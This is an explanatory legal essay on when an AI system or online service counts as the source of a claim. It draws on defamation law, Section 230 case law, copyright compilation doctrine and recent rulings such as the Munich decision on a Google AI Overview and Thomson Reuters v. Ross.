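# When Does Selecting, Summarizing or Recombining Other People's Text Make an AI System the Author of a Claim?

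## What is the difference between the source of a claim and a conduit for it?

On 20 January 2026, Google answered a search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" with an AI Overview, a generated summary shown above the search results. According to the regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026), the summary contained the claims that the firm was known for dubious business practices and that it also traded under the names of other, disreputable companies. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with those companies, and the first page listed did not mention the publisher.

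The source of a claim is the party to whom people attribute it as that party's own statement. A conduit passes on someone else's claim without making it its own. A reporter who writes that the mayor took bribes is a source, and the postal service that delivers the newspaper is a conduit. Those who choose, cut, order and reword what other people have written are harder to classify, and an operator, meaning a company that offers an AI system or online service, can now do all of this by machine. The false connection in Google's overview appeared in none of the linked pages, and no Google employee had typed it, but the Munich judges ruled that the overview was Google's own statement. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability far from ordinary.

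### Publisher, distributor and conduit

Long before search engines, courts in common-law countries had to decide who answers for a defamatory statement, a false claim that damages someone's reputation, when several parties have had a hand in spreading it. American law came to recognize three roles, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *47 U.S.C. § 230 and the Publisher/Distributor/Platform Distinction* lays out. A publisher, such as a newspaper, prints or broadcasts material, including material that outsiders send in. A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, hands over copies that someone else printed. A conduit, such as a telephone company, carries whatever its customers say. (The blog's own word for a conduit is "platform".)

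They differ a good deal in what they must know before they are liable. Under the rule for publishers in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable "as if he had originally published it" (reprinted in Yale Law Tech, 2021). Under this old rule, a newspaper was therefore liable for a libellous letter to the editor much as it was for its own reporting, whether or not the editor knew the letter was false. The Supreme Court later required negligence in many libel cases and knowledge of falsehood in some. That helps newspapers more with outsiders' letters than with their own employees' articles, because an employee is more likely to have been negligent or to have known the statement was false.

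Distributors are liable only if they know, or have "reason to know", that the material is defamatory. A distributor has reason to know when it has information from which a reasonably intelligent person would infer this. A bookseller does not have to read every book, but can be liable for leaving a book on the shelf after learning that it probably libels somebody.

According to The Volokh Conspiracy, conduits were not liable at all, even after a complaint. But according to *Lunney v. Prodigy*, a note in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, telephone and telegraph companies were safe only while they did not know that the sender had no legal privilege to send the message. The case behind that note involved an impostor who used a teenager's name to send a threatening email through the online service Prodigy. In *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co.*, Judge Rosenblatt (1999) held for New York's highest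 court that an email provider is "merely a conduit" and so not a publisher. Rosenblatt added that even if it were a publisher, it would have a qualified privilege, which malice or bad faith defeats.

Rosenblatt took the reason from an earlier case about a telephone company. The company had not helped to prepare the message, exercised any discretion over its communication or assumed responsibility for it. That is a fairly demanding description of a conduit. An operator whose system writes a summary helps to prepare the message, so the telephone rule as stated does not cover that operator.

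The three rules depend on how free the carrier was to refuse the material and how much it could be expected to know about it, not on who composed the words. Selection alone does not make a bookseller a publisher, because booksellers have always selected what they sell.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

Two cases from the 1990s tested these roles online, and *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, a course page on internet law, includes edited versions of both opinions. CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources, including Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. One independent company wrote the newsletter, and another managed the forum that carried it. According to the complaint, Rumorville's publisher called a competing service a "new start-up scam" in April 1990, and the competitor sued CompuServe. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New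 York compared CompuServe to an electronic library. The company had no opportunity to read an issue before it went online and had no more editorial control over it than a newsstand has. The court therefore applied the distributor's rule, and the plaintiffs lost because they could not point to facts suggesting that CompuServe knew or had reason to know of the statements.

In October 1994 an unidentified user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud over a share offering. Prodigy argued that no staff could review the roughly 60,000 messages its users posted each day. But it had advertised itself as a family service and compared itself to a responsible newspaper. Its software screened messages for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" enforced guidelines and could delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Justice Ain (1995)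 agreed that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops and libraries, but held that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control".

It mattered to Ain that Prodigy used its control. The opinion discusses an earlier case in which apple growers sued local television stations for relaying a network programme. The stations had the contractual right, the technical means and three hours to cut the programme but did not, and the court declined to hold them responsible. Prodigy both promised the public that it would exercise control and did so. By removing some abuse, it therefore risked a publisher's liability for everything it left up, while a service that read nothing had only the lighter duties of a library.

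The Volokh Conspiracy objects to this reasoning, arguing that librarians and booksellers have always been able to choose their stock, and to remove items from it, without losing a distributor's protection. In 1999, Rosenblatt also refused to treat Prodigy as the publisher of bulletin board messages merely because it had excluded vulgarities from some of them, since its role in millions of others remained passive. The objection seems right about deletion. Removing one user's insult is poor evidence that Prodigy had adopted another user's accusation of fraud, whose wording it never changed. Neither case dealt with a company that rewrites the accusation, which is a different kind of intervention.

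### Section 230 and the European hosting exemption

The Prodigy decision gave online services a reason not to moderate, and Congress responded within a year. Rozenshtein (2023), in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230*, notes that the conference report listed overruling the decision among the law's specific purposes. The law's title in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, fits that aim, but its main provision, Section 230(c)(1), goes further. No court may treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". As Rozenshtein points out, Congress could have barred only claims that rest on a service's moderation, but it chose broader wording.

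Much then depends on who counts as an information content provider. *When Curation Becomes Creation* (Liu, Hadfield-Menell and Lipton, 2021) quotes the statutory definition: any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" available online. Because responsibility can be partial, the same text can have two providers. The test also differs from the one in the Prodigy case. A service can delete as many posts as it likes and keep its immunity for the rest, because those still come from users. It has no such immunity for information that it created or helped to develop, because it is itself a provider of that information. The statute leaves the courts to decide how much help counts as development.

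The European Union's hosting exemption, now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, shields a service from liability for material it stores for users until it knows, or should know, that the material is illegal. This puts the service in roughly the same position as the bookseller. Courts can still order the service to end or prevent an infringement.

### Three roles inside one speaker

Both statutes assume that someone else provided the information, which is what is in dispute with a generated summary. The everyday idea of a "speaker" is too coarse to settle the dispute. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) distinguishes three roles: the animator, who physically produces the utterance; the author, who selected the sentiments and the words that express them; and the principal, "someone who is committed to what the words say". Goodwin and Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*,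 describe the principal as the party who is socially responsible for what is said.

In ordinary conversation, one person usually fills all three roles. But when a politician reads out a speech that an aide wrote, the aide is the author and the politician is the animator and principal. If an interpreter translates the speech, the interpreter chooses every word the foreign audience hears, but Goffman still counts this as speaking for someone else and in someone else's words. The audience holds the politician to the content. So new wording alone does not make a go-between the principal, and a company that runs a summarizer could fairly ask for the same treatment whenever the summary is faithful.

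A machine summary splits the roles further than Goffman's examples do. Google's results page is the animator, since the words appear there. The author's role is divided between the people who wrote the linked pages, who supplied the sentiments, and a language model, which supplied the words. If the summary is faithful, those writers are still the principals, as in the interpreter's case. In the Munich case they were not the principals of the central claim, because no writer of a linked page had committed to a connection between the publisher and the other companies. The model is hard to count as the principal, because a principal in Goffman's sense is a person acting in some social capacity. Either the claim has no principal or the principal is Google, which told the court that it had not made third parties' information its own.

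The form of a sentence also affects whom readers take to be committed to a claim. Goffman observes that listeners take a bare statement to be the speaker's own belief, whereas "she said" introduces another speaker. The overview of 20 January began with a plain "yes" and then described the firm's reputation and methods without attributing the description to anyone. A second overview, six days later, also began with "yes" but attributed some of the complaints to "many of those affected". Such attribution shifts the commitment to the people cited only if they made the claim. If they did not, it adds a second falsehood, about them, which can itself be a legal wrong. Rosenblatt cites an older New York decision that a scholar could sue a newspaper company for libel because it had credited her with a flawed article that someone else wrote.

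### From choosing articles to choosing words

If the author is the one who selects, it matters how large the selected pieces are. Liu and colleagues use the size of the pieces to define a spectrum from curation to creation. At one end they put the Drudge Report, a news site made up of links to whole articles elsewhere, which is closer to a playlist than to a song. At the other end is the blogger or overworked journalist who does no original reporting but assembles words, phrases and quotations already online into a new post. Most readers would call that creation. In between, they imagine someone who takes single sentences from all over the internet, strips them of their context and arranges them into whatever picture of a debate is wanted. They argue that this curator of sentences is more like the curator of words than the curator of articles.

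The smaller the pieces a selector works with, the more different statements it can build. Someone who can only link to whole articles can give one view more prominence than another, but each article still makes its own author's case. Someone who chooses word by word can state anything. Choosing sentences falls in between, but Liu and colleagues note that the largest platforms hold so many posts that nearly every assertion, true or false, already appears somewhere. Selecting from that many sentences starts to give some of the freedom of choosing words. Their example from 2021 was Twitter's Explore page, which gave a topic a title and picked a few posts, out of as many as millions, to represent the story. They expected platforms to add paraphrases and summaries in time, and a generated search summary is indeed composed word by word.

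Piece size is still an imperfect guide. A careful paraphrase may add no claim to the original, even though every word is newly chosen. Two accurate sentences about different companies, placed side by side, can suggest a connection that neither writer drew. The spectrum tracks how free the selector is to make a new claim, but only comparing the result with the original material shows whether the selector used that freedom.

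Liu and colleagues do not champion any single point on the spectrum as the cutoff, and they leave open whether a legal system that relies on such a distinction is workable. They also doubt that there must be only one creator. For example, the Beastie Boys built the album *Paul's Boutique* largely from samples, and people seem comfortable crediting both the band and the musicians it sampled.

### Whether the system is an author, and whether the operator answers

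So far, "who made the claim?" has covered two separate questions. The first is whether the system is an author, meaning that the wording or the claim itself originated in its processing and not in the material it drew on. The second is whether the operator is responsible for the text. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, give a clear example of a claim that originated in the system. ChatGPT 3.5 stated that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, though no such finding existed. They suspect that the model had associated Lemley's name with trade secrets because he has written articles on the subject. Yet they also insist that AI systems are not persons, and describe them as conduits for the training data, the developers' training choices and random variation. Nobody can sue the model, so establishing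 that it is the author does not settle whether the operator is responsible.

Older cases show that someone can be liable for a claim without being its source. A newspaper that prints a libellous letter is liable for it, and so is a bookseller who ignores a warning that a book is libellous. Conversely, a company whose system invented a falsehood may still escape libel damages, because American defamation law also requires fault, which means at least negligence by the publisher.

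*Stratton Oakmont* also contains a route to liability through agency, which has drawn less attention than the ruling on editorial control. Under Prodigy's contract with the Board Leader of "Money Talk", Board Leaders were not Prodigy's agents. Ain held that this one was an agent for the purposes of the suit, because Prodigy directed and supervised the work, and "talismanic language does not determine an agency relationship". By analogy, an operator might be liable for what its system writes because it designs and controls the system, whether or not the system is an author. The analogy is imperfect because agency, as Ain defines it, requires both sides to consent, and it is doubtful that a language model can consent.

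## When does selecting and arranging other people's material count as authorship in copyright law?

Under section 101 of the US Copyright Act, a compilation is a work formed by collecting and assembling existing materials or data that are "selected, coordinated, or arranged" so that the result as a whole is an original work of authorship. An anthology of poems usually qualifies, and a list of recommended restaurants may. Under section 103(b), the compiler's copyright covers only what the compiler contributed, not the existing material. The editor of an anthology can therefore own the copyright in the choice and order of the poems, while the poets keep their rights in the poems themselves.

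The phrase "in such a way" implies that some selecting and arranging is not enough. Congress left it to the courts to decide how much is enough.

### The Kansas telephone directory

Until 1991, some American courts based copyright in a compilation on how hard the compiler had worked. Under this "sweat of the brow" doctrine, a publisher who had collected names and addresses door to door could stop a rival from copying the list, because the rival ought to do its own collecting. Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991) ended the doctrine.

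Rural was the telephone company for several communities in northwest Kansas, and a state regulation required it to issue an updated directory every year. Its white pages listed subscribers alphabetically, with their towns and phone numbers. Feist published directories for larger areas and wanted Rural's listings for one that covered 11 telephone service areas. O'Connor recounts that when Rural refused to license the listings, Feist took the ones it needed anyway. Feist altered many of them, but 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in its directory were identical to Rural's. Four of those were fictitious listings that Rural had included to catch copiers.

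Rural won in both lower courts and lost in the Supreme Court. O'Connor started from the principle that nobody is the author of a fact. A census taker who reports a town's population has discovered the figure, not created it. The Constitution allows Congress to give copyright to authors, and a work has an author only if it is original. To be original, it must have been created independently and show some minimal degree of creativity, no matter how much labour went into it.

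A collection of facts can still meet this standard, because compilers typically choose which facts to include, what order to put them in and how to arrange them for readers. O'Connor called the required level of creativity extremely low and expected most compilations to reach it. Rural's white pages did not reach it, because Rural had listed everyone who had a telephone, a choice the state had arguably made for it, and had put the names in alphabetical order, which was so customary that O'Connor called it practically inevitable.

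Even a compiler who qualifies for copyright gets only what O'Connor called "thin" protection. A competitor may use every fact from the compilation in a rival work, provided that the rival work does not have the same selection and arrangement. If the compiler described the facts in original words, competitors may not copy those words, but they may still use the facts.

### Pitchers, used cars and bean curd shops

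The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, soon applied this standard to a compilation less mechanical than the white pages. *Key Publications v. Chinatown Today* (1991) concerned a directory of businesses for New York's Chinese-American community. Its compiler had collected business cards, left out firms she did not expect to stay open for long, and sorted about 9,000 listings into more than 260 categories, including one for bean curd and bean sprout shops. Judge Winter held that both the selection and the arrangement were original. But Key still lost, because its copyright gave only thin protection. About three quarters of the rival directory's roughly 2,000 listings also appeared in Key's, but the rival had grouped them into 28 categories of its own and had not reproduced Key's selection as a whole.

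George Kregos sold newspapers a form that gave nine statistics about the starting pitchers in each day's baseball games. He sued the Associated Press after it began publishing a nearly identical form. In *Kregos v. Associated Press* (1991), Judge Newman reasoned that the scores of available pitching statistics could be combined in thousands of ways, and that no earlier form had used Kregos's combination or one very close to it. A jury could therefore find his selection original, although he had no claim to any of the statistics themselves.

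The Associated Press also relied on the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect an expression if there are so few ways to express an idea that owning the words would mean owning the idea. Newman saw that almost any selection could lose protection under this argument if one defined the idea narrowly enough, for instance as the idea that these nine statistics predict the winner. He distinguished selections by their purpose. He thought it doubtful that a doctor could own a list of symptoms that help to diagnose a disease, even if other doctors might have listed different ones, because others need such a list to think about the disease. A choice of baseball statistics is closer to a matter of taste, and little is lost if one person owns it.

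*CCC Information Services v. Maclean Hunter Market Reports* (1994) concerned whether copyright could protect the numbers in a compilation. Maclean Hunter published the *Red Book*, in which its editors estimated what used cars of each model and age would be worth in different regions over the following weeks. CCC loaded these values into a database and sold them. Judge Leval rejected CCC's argument that the values were facts, because the editors had predicted them by weighing many kinds of information and using professional judgment, rather than reporting past prices or applying a formula to them. CCC had copied nearly all of the values, so it infringed even a thin copyright.

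This case comes nearest of the four to the question of who made a claim. The editors originated the statement that a particular car will fetch $6,000 next month and were also the people committed to it, so they were both author and principal in Goffman's terms. Kregos was author and principal only of the implied opinion that the nine statistics on his form were worth a bettor's attention, not of the statistics themselves.

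The publisher West lost the last of the four cases, *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998). West prints court opinions, whose text anyone may copy, and adds details such as parallel citations, the lawyers' names and notes on what later happened to the case. A competitor, HyperLaw, wanted to copy the opinions with these additions but without West's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. The appeals court upheld a ruling that the additions lacked even minimal creativity. Legal convention or the needs of lawyers had often left West little real choice about what to include. Judge Jacobs noted that an editor of public documents aims above all to be faithful to them, "so that the creative is the enemy of the true". In a companion case decided the same day, the court refused to protect West's page numbers, which a computer program had inserted automatically.

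In all of these disputes, the judges looked for evidence that the compiler had real alternatives to choose from. Including everything is not a selection, and neither is including what everyone in the trade includes. Compilers had a stronger claim if they had departed from custom, or had used judgment where a rival could not identify a rule that would have produced the same result. Accuracy did not help their claim and could even weaken it, because an editor who must follow someone else's text closely has less room for choice. A company that defends its AI summaries as faithful to the linked pages is therefore giving a reason to doubt that it is an author in the copyright sense.

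### The sculptor's analogy in Thomson Reuters v. Ross

West's headnotes, which HyperLaw had not copied, came before a court in a dispute over training an AI system. West is now part of Thomson Reuters, and its opinions and headnotes are on Westlaw, a legal research service. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a search engine to answer legal questions with passages from court opinions. According to Bibas (2025) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Thomson Reuters refused to license its content to a competitor, so Ross bought about 25,000 "Bulk Memos" from the company LegalEase. Each memo contained a legal question with good and bad answers, and lawyers had written the questions while looking at Westlaw's headnotes.

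The headnotes and memo questions in the case are under seal, so Bibas invented an example of the copying, based on the *Feist* opinion. O'Connor had written there that a work is original if its author created it independently and it has at least a minimal degree of creativity. In his example headnote, Bibas restates this in about half as many words. For the memo question, he turns the headnote into a question with nearly the same wording.

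In 2023 Bibas ruled that a headnote's originality depended on how much its text overlapped with the opinion's, which was a question for a jury. He changed his mind before the trial, and in 2025 he held that the headnotes as a group are an original compilation and that each headnote is also an original work by itself. He compared the editor to a sculptor. A block of raw marble can't be copyrighted, but a sculpture can, because the sculptor chose what to cut away and what to leave. He reasoned that even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion is "a carefully chosen fraction of the whole", and that the choice expresses the editor's idea of which point of law is important.

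Ross argued in its appeal brief that the headnotes are not copyrightable, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). It said that a sentence from a judicial opinion cannot become someone's property merely because an editor has isolated it. A group of competing companies, Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), argued in a brief supporting Ross that individual headnotes lack originality and that the merger doctrine bars protection for them. Thomson Reuters replied in its *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) that headnotes are neither mere quotations nor dictated by convention, and relied on its selection and arrangement of them.

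The marble analogy is weakest for a headnote that quotes the opinion verbatim. A block of marble contains no figure until the sculptor carves one, whereas the quoted sentence already had its words, order and meaning when the judge wrote it. The editor adds the judgment that this sentence matters. Copyright does not protect ideas, and Bibas's theory comes close to that limit, since he himself describes the editor's contribution as an "idea about what the important point of law" is. The theory works better as an account of who is responsible for what. If the editor picks out a sentence in which the court was only setting out the losing side's argument, the words are still the judge's, but the editor is responsible for the suggestion that they state the law.

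Bibas compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the matching memo questions and opinions, and ruled for Thomson Reuters on the 2,243 where the question closely tracked the wording of the headnote but not that of the opinion. He did not base any finding of infringement on a headnote that copied the opinion word for word. He applied the principle that the less protectable expression a work contains, the more similar a copy must be to infringe. The same principle underlies the Ninth Circuit's rule that only a virtually identical copy infringes a thin copyright, though he did not adopt that rule. Elsewhere in the ruling, he conceded that the headnotes are "not that creative" compared with a novel.

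Bibas also considered the Key Number System, the numbered list of legal topics under which Westlaw files cases and headnotes. Ross alleged that a rote computer program did most of the sorting and that the main topics were those of any law school course. Bibas held that neither point mattered, because Thomson Reuters had chosen one of many logical ways to organize the law, and a compilation need not be novel so long as its maker did not copy it. He was more generous to the compiler than the Second Circuit had been about page numbers. The two rulings are compatible if the originality is in the topic scheme that people devised rather than in the program's sorting.

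On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the ruling. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, treats the dispute as an ordinary copyright case and concludes that the headnotes show a creative spark and that Ross's copying was not fair use. Her account of how editors write headnotes contains support for both sides. Editors must follow precise guidelines, keep to 800 characters where possible and generally use the language of the opinion, which narrows their choices. But they must also decide which points are most important and give each headnote enough context to make sense to someone who has not read the opinion. The court did not rule on the Key Number System, because Ross did not challenge the system's originality in its briefs.

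In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen, writing for Authors Alliance, a group that represents authors who want their work widely read, says that the court got merger wrong. Bibas had rejected that defence in one sentence, saying that there are many ways to express a point of law. That is true of most points of law, but an editor who must be accurate, brief and close to the court's own words has far fewer options than a writer without those constraints. Newman's example of the doctor with the list of symptoms suggests a further worry, because lawyers need short statements of the law to work with it.

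Ross has asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel repeatedly "asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Even if the ruling stands, it does not cover generated answers, because Ross's system returned passages that judges had written and composed nothing, as both courts noted. Lawyers still expect parties in the pending generative AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

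### The European standard

European Union law requires a little more than a creative spark. Under the Database Directive of 1996, copyright protects a database only if the selection or arrangement of its contents is the author's own intellectual creation. The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in *Football Dataco v Yahoo! UK* (2012), a case about the fixture lists of the English and Scottish football leagues. Drawing up a season's fixtures takes considerable skill, because the organizers have to reconcile the clubs' wishes with a set of scheduling rules. The court held that this skill did not count, because it went into creating the data (which teams play on which day) and not into selecting or arranging them. The author must have made "free and creative choices", so a database fails the test if technical considerations or rules leave no room for them.

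Leval had credited the *Red Book*'s editors with the intellectual work of producing the data, a kind of effort that the European judges disregarded. The difference matters for generated summaries because when several pages are combined into a new statement, that statement is a new piece of data. Under the European test for databases, the work of making it would not count towards authorship of the collection, however inventive it was.

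### When a machine does the selecting

The compilers discussed so far all employed people, but the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and Thaler lost in a federal district court in 2023 and again on appeal in March 2025. In the appeal, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett reasoned that parts of the Copyright Act make no sense if the author is a machine. Under the Act, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, passes to the author's heirs and changes hands by a signed document. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the system, but the court would not consider this argument because he had not made it to the Copyright Office. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case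 in March 2026.

The decision does not rule out copyright for people who use AI as a tool, and the Copyright Office has used the law of compilations to decide what they own. In 2023 it reconsidered the registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book for which Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text and generated the pictures with the image generator Midjourney. The Office let Kashtanova keep the copyright in the text and in the selection and arrangement of words and pictures. It excluded the individual pictures because a person who types a prompt into Midjourney cannot predict the result and so does not control it as an artist controls a drawing.

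Kent Keirsey, the head of the software company Invoke, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by generating an image and then repeatedly marking off a region, having the software fill it with new material and picking the version to keep. He did this about 35 times. The Copyright Office at first refused to register the picture, but accepted it in January 2025 based on the human selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material. Keirsey has no copyright in the individual fragments, just as Key's compiler had none in the listings.

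The Office set out its general position the same month, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that prompts alone do not give the user enough control over the output to be its author, however many times the user revises them. The report compares choosing one result from a series of uncontrolled options to tending a "living garden". But a person may hold copyright in a creative arrangement of generated material, in creative changes to it, and in any of their own work that remains visible in the output.

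These decisions suggest that a typical AI Overview has no author under copyright law. The person searching has only typed a query. Google's engineers built the system, but none of them chose the passages for a particular answer or decided what to leave out. Bibas's remarks on the Key Number System would only partly help them argue that people designed the method and left the rest to a program. Westlaw's editors had fixed the categories in advance, so their choices were visible in the scheme, but nobody has written a scheme that would let a reader work out what a language model will include in its next summary.

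### Owning an arrangement and answering for a claim

Copyright lawyers are used to dividing a single text among several contributors, and the same approach works well for attributing claims. Suppose a summary quotes two customers' complaints about late deliveries under the heading "known frauds". The customers are the source of the complaints, but whoever chose the heading is the source of the accusation, even if most of the words in the summary are the customers'. It also helps to ask, as in copyright, whether the compiler had real alternatives, because a compiler who could easily have put together a different account cannot plausibly say that the material dictated this one.

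However, the originality test does not depend on whether someone has made a new claim. Bibas's imaginary headnote counts as original even though it only restates what O'Connor had already said. If a careless editor had added the word "not" to it, the word would have been far too small a contribution to earn a copyright, but the headnote would then have attributed the opposite of its ruling to the Supreme Court. The added word matters much more than the rephrasing to anyone who relies on a summary or is described in it.

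Invented facts show the same mismatch. In *Corbello v. Valli* (2020), a dispute over the musical *Jersey Boys*, the Ninth Circuit held that an author who has presented a book as true cannot later claim copyright in parts of it by saying they were made up. Others can therefore use a falsehood offered as fact as freely as a real fact. O'Connor likewise gave no separate protection to the four imaginary subscribers in Rural's directory. These were the only entries Rural had made up. Rural was plainly the source of the claim that these people had telephones in Kansas, and Feist had merely repeated it.

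Courts can also set the bar for ownership this low because the right a compiler gains is narrow. Key's competitors could still list every business in Chinatown. Liability for a claim isn't limited in this way, because a publisher is liable for the whole of a libel and not just for its position on the page. A bookseller with good taste makes a selection at least as creative as a list of nine baseball statistics. If that were enough to make the bookseller the source of the claims in the books, the distributor's rule would disappear, and every library would be liable for the books on its shelves as a newspaper is for its columns.

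In other cases the copyright standard is too strict a test of who made a claim. Rural's white pages involved too little creativity to have an author under copyright law, but if Rural had printed the wrong number for a doctor, patients who reached a stranger would have been right to blame Rural, because it had made the statement. Machine-written text is an extreme case. When the Copyright Office finds that such text has no human author, anyone may copy it, which harms few people. If the same finding also determined who is responsible for the text, a person defamed by it would have nobody to sue, and a company could escape responsibility for its summaries by replacing its editors with a model.

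## When does an online service answer for information that others supplied?

Section 230 gives a service no immunity for information it helped create or develop. Users generally write their own posts, so most of the lawsuits have been about whether the service helped develop them. Courts have let services do a lot to other people's material before calling it development.

### Hosting, selecting and asking questions

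On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) posted a hoax advertisement for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The user told buyers to call the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man, and ask for "Ken". Zeran phoned AOL the same day, but more messages appeared, and by 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for removing the messages too slowly, refusing to post retractions and failing to screen out similar messages. In the Fourth Circuit's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson held that Section 230 bars lawsuits over the "traditional editorial functions" of a publisher. He counted among these the decisions to run a message, delay it, take it down or "alter" it.

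The ruling also freed online services from the bookseller's duty to act on a warning. Zeran had argued that AOL, like a distributor, was liable once he had told it about the hoax. Wilkinson treated distributor liability as one kind of publisher liability, so he held that the statute barred both. The Fourth Circuit (2022) acknowledged that Justice Thomas of the Supreme Court questions this step, but it still follows *Zeran*. AOL had only stored and displayed the messages, so the court did not have to decide how much a service may alter them. Later judges had to work out what Wilkinson meant by "alter", which could cover anything from correcting a comma to reversing the meaning of a sentence.

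Ton Cremers, who edited a newsletter and website about museum security, did slightly more than AOL. In 1999 a handyman named Robert Smith emailed him about a client, the lawyer Ellen Batzel. Smith wrote that she had boasted of descending from one of Hitler's right-hand men, and that he believed the paintings in her house had been looted during the war. Cremers made minor changes to the wording and sent the message to hundreds of museum security officials, insurance investigators and police officers. Batzel denied the story and said she had lost several prominent clients because of it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), Judge Berzon held that Cremers had not developed the email, because selecting and lightly editing it had left its "basic form and message" intact.

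Berzon added that the service is immune only if a reasonable person in its position would think the author had provided the information for publication online. Smith said he had never expected online publication, and she sent the case back to the trial court on that point. The Digital Media Law Project's case file lists a 2005 judgment for Cremers. Berzon's example of something an author has not "provided" is a magazine article published only on paper. Section 230 may therefore not protect a service that draws on scanned magazines or private letters, even if it reproduces them exactly.

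The dating site Matchmaker shaped its members' profiles with a questionnaire of more than fifty multiple-choice questions and up to eighteen essay questions, but it did not edit the profiles. In October 1999 someone in Berlin filled in the questionnaire posing as the actress Christianne Carafano, gave her home address and chose answers suggesting that she wanted a one-night stand. Carafano received threatening and sexually explicit messages, and she and her son stayed away from home for months. The trial court denied Matchmaker immunity because it found that the site had provided part of the profile's content. In the Ninth Circuit's *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com, Inc.* (2003), Judge Thomas disagreed, reasoning that a profile has no content until a user creates it. The impostor alone had chosen the answers, and Matchmaker had passed on the address and the most suggestive comments unaltered.

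Thomas also wrote that a service keeps its immunity, no matter how it edits or selects material, if a third party "willingly provides the essential published content". Read literally, this would protect almost any rewriting of someone else's text. The same court later called some of the language in *Carafano* "unduly broad".

### Snippets, stars and map pins

In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune from a suit over a search result that showed the words "indecency with a child" just before Colin O'Kroley's name. O'Kroley, who found the result when he searched for himself, had never been involved in such a case. The Texas Advance Sheet, a service that summarizes court opinions, had listed one of his lawsuits directly after a child-indecency case, and only an ellipsis separated the two in the preview. Anyone who clicked on the link would have seen that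 the cases were unrelated. O'Kroley sued Google and others for $19.2 trillion. Judge Sutton held that Google's automated changes, such as removing spaces and altering the font, were ordinary editing and left its immunity intact. O'Kroley argued that the ellipsis had linked him to a crime, but Sutton replied that it was already in the Advance Sheet's own preview and Google had not added it.

His answer does not settle what would have happened if Google's software had removed the text between the two cases. Sutton also noted that developing information does not include the functions of an ordinary search engine, which might have been enough to protect Google anyway. But O'Kroley complained about an impression that arose only because the preview left out that text. If Google had removed it, Google could not have said that the false impression came from someone else.

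Yelp combines users' ratings of a local business into an overall star rating that no single reviewer wrote. After a user called Sarah K gave Douglas Kimzey's locksmith business one star and an angry review, Kimzey argued that Yelp's rating system had turned the review into Yelp's own content. In the Ninth Circuit's *Douglas Kimzey v. Yelp! Inc* (2016), Judge McKeown replied that the stars did nothing to "enhance the defamatory sting" of Sarah K's words. She called the rating system a neutral tool that reduces users' ratings to a single figure, which she counted as user-generated data. A California court had reasoned similarly about the coloured stars that eBay awarded to sellers with enough positive feedback.

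An average rating is, in a small way, a new statement. If one customer gives a locksmith one star and another gives five, neither has given three. But anyone who applied the same formula to the same ratings would get the same result, and Yelp does not have to judge the locksmith to calculate it. No formula turns forty complaints and compliments into the sentence "customers find this firm unreliable", so a written summary of the same reviews is closer to the *Red Book*'s used-car values, which rested on its editors' judgment.

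In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., allowed a service to draw an inference of its own. Locksmiths complained that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had filled their online maps with scam firms posing as local businesses. Some of these firms had given only a general location, but the software put a pin at a particular spot. The court held that turning the firms' information into pins was not development, because the information came from the firms and the software treated honest and dishonest ones alike. Although a pin could be more precise than anything the firm had claimed, the deceptive claim was that a local locksmith existed at all, and the scammers had supplied that claim.

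### Choosing a post and commenting on it

Sarah Jones, a teacher and Cincinnati Bengals cheerleader, sued the gossip site TheDirty.com over users' posts about her sex life. The site's staff had chosen which submissions to publish, and its operator, Nik Richie, had added his own comments. A jury found for Jones, but the Sixth Circuit overturned the verdict in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014). It distinguished the steps needed to display content from "responsibility for what makes the displayed content illegal or actionable", a passage McKeown quotes in *Kimzey*. Richie was the information content provider of his own comments, but Jones had not claimed that those comments were defamatory. The court also rejected the theory that he was responsible for the users' posts because he had adopted them.

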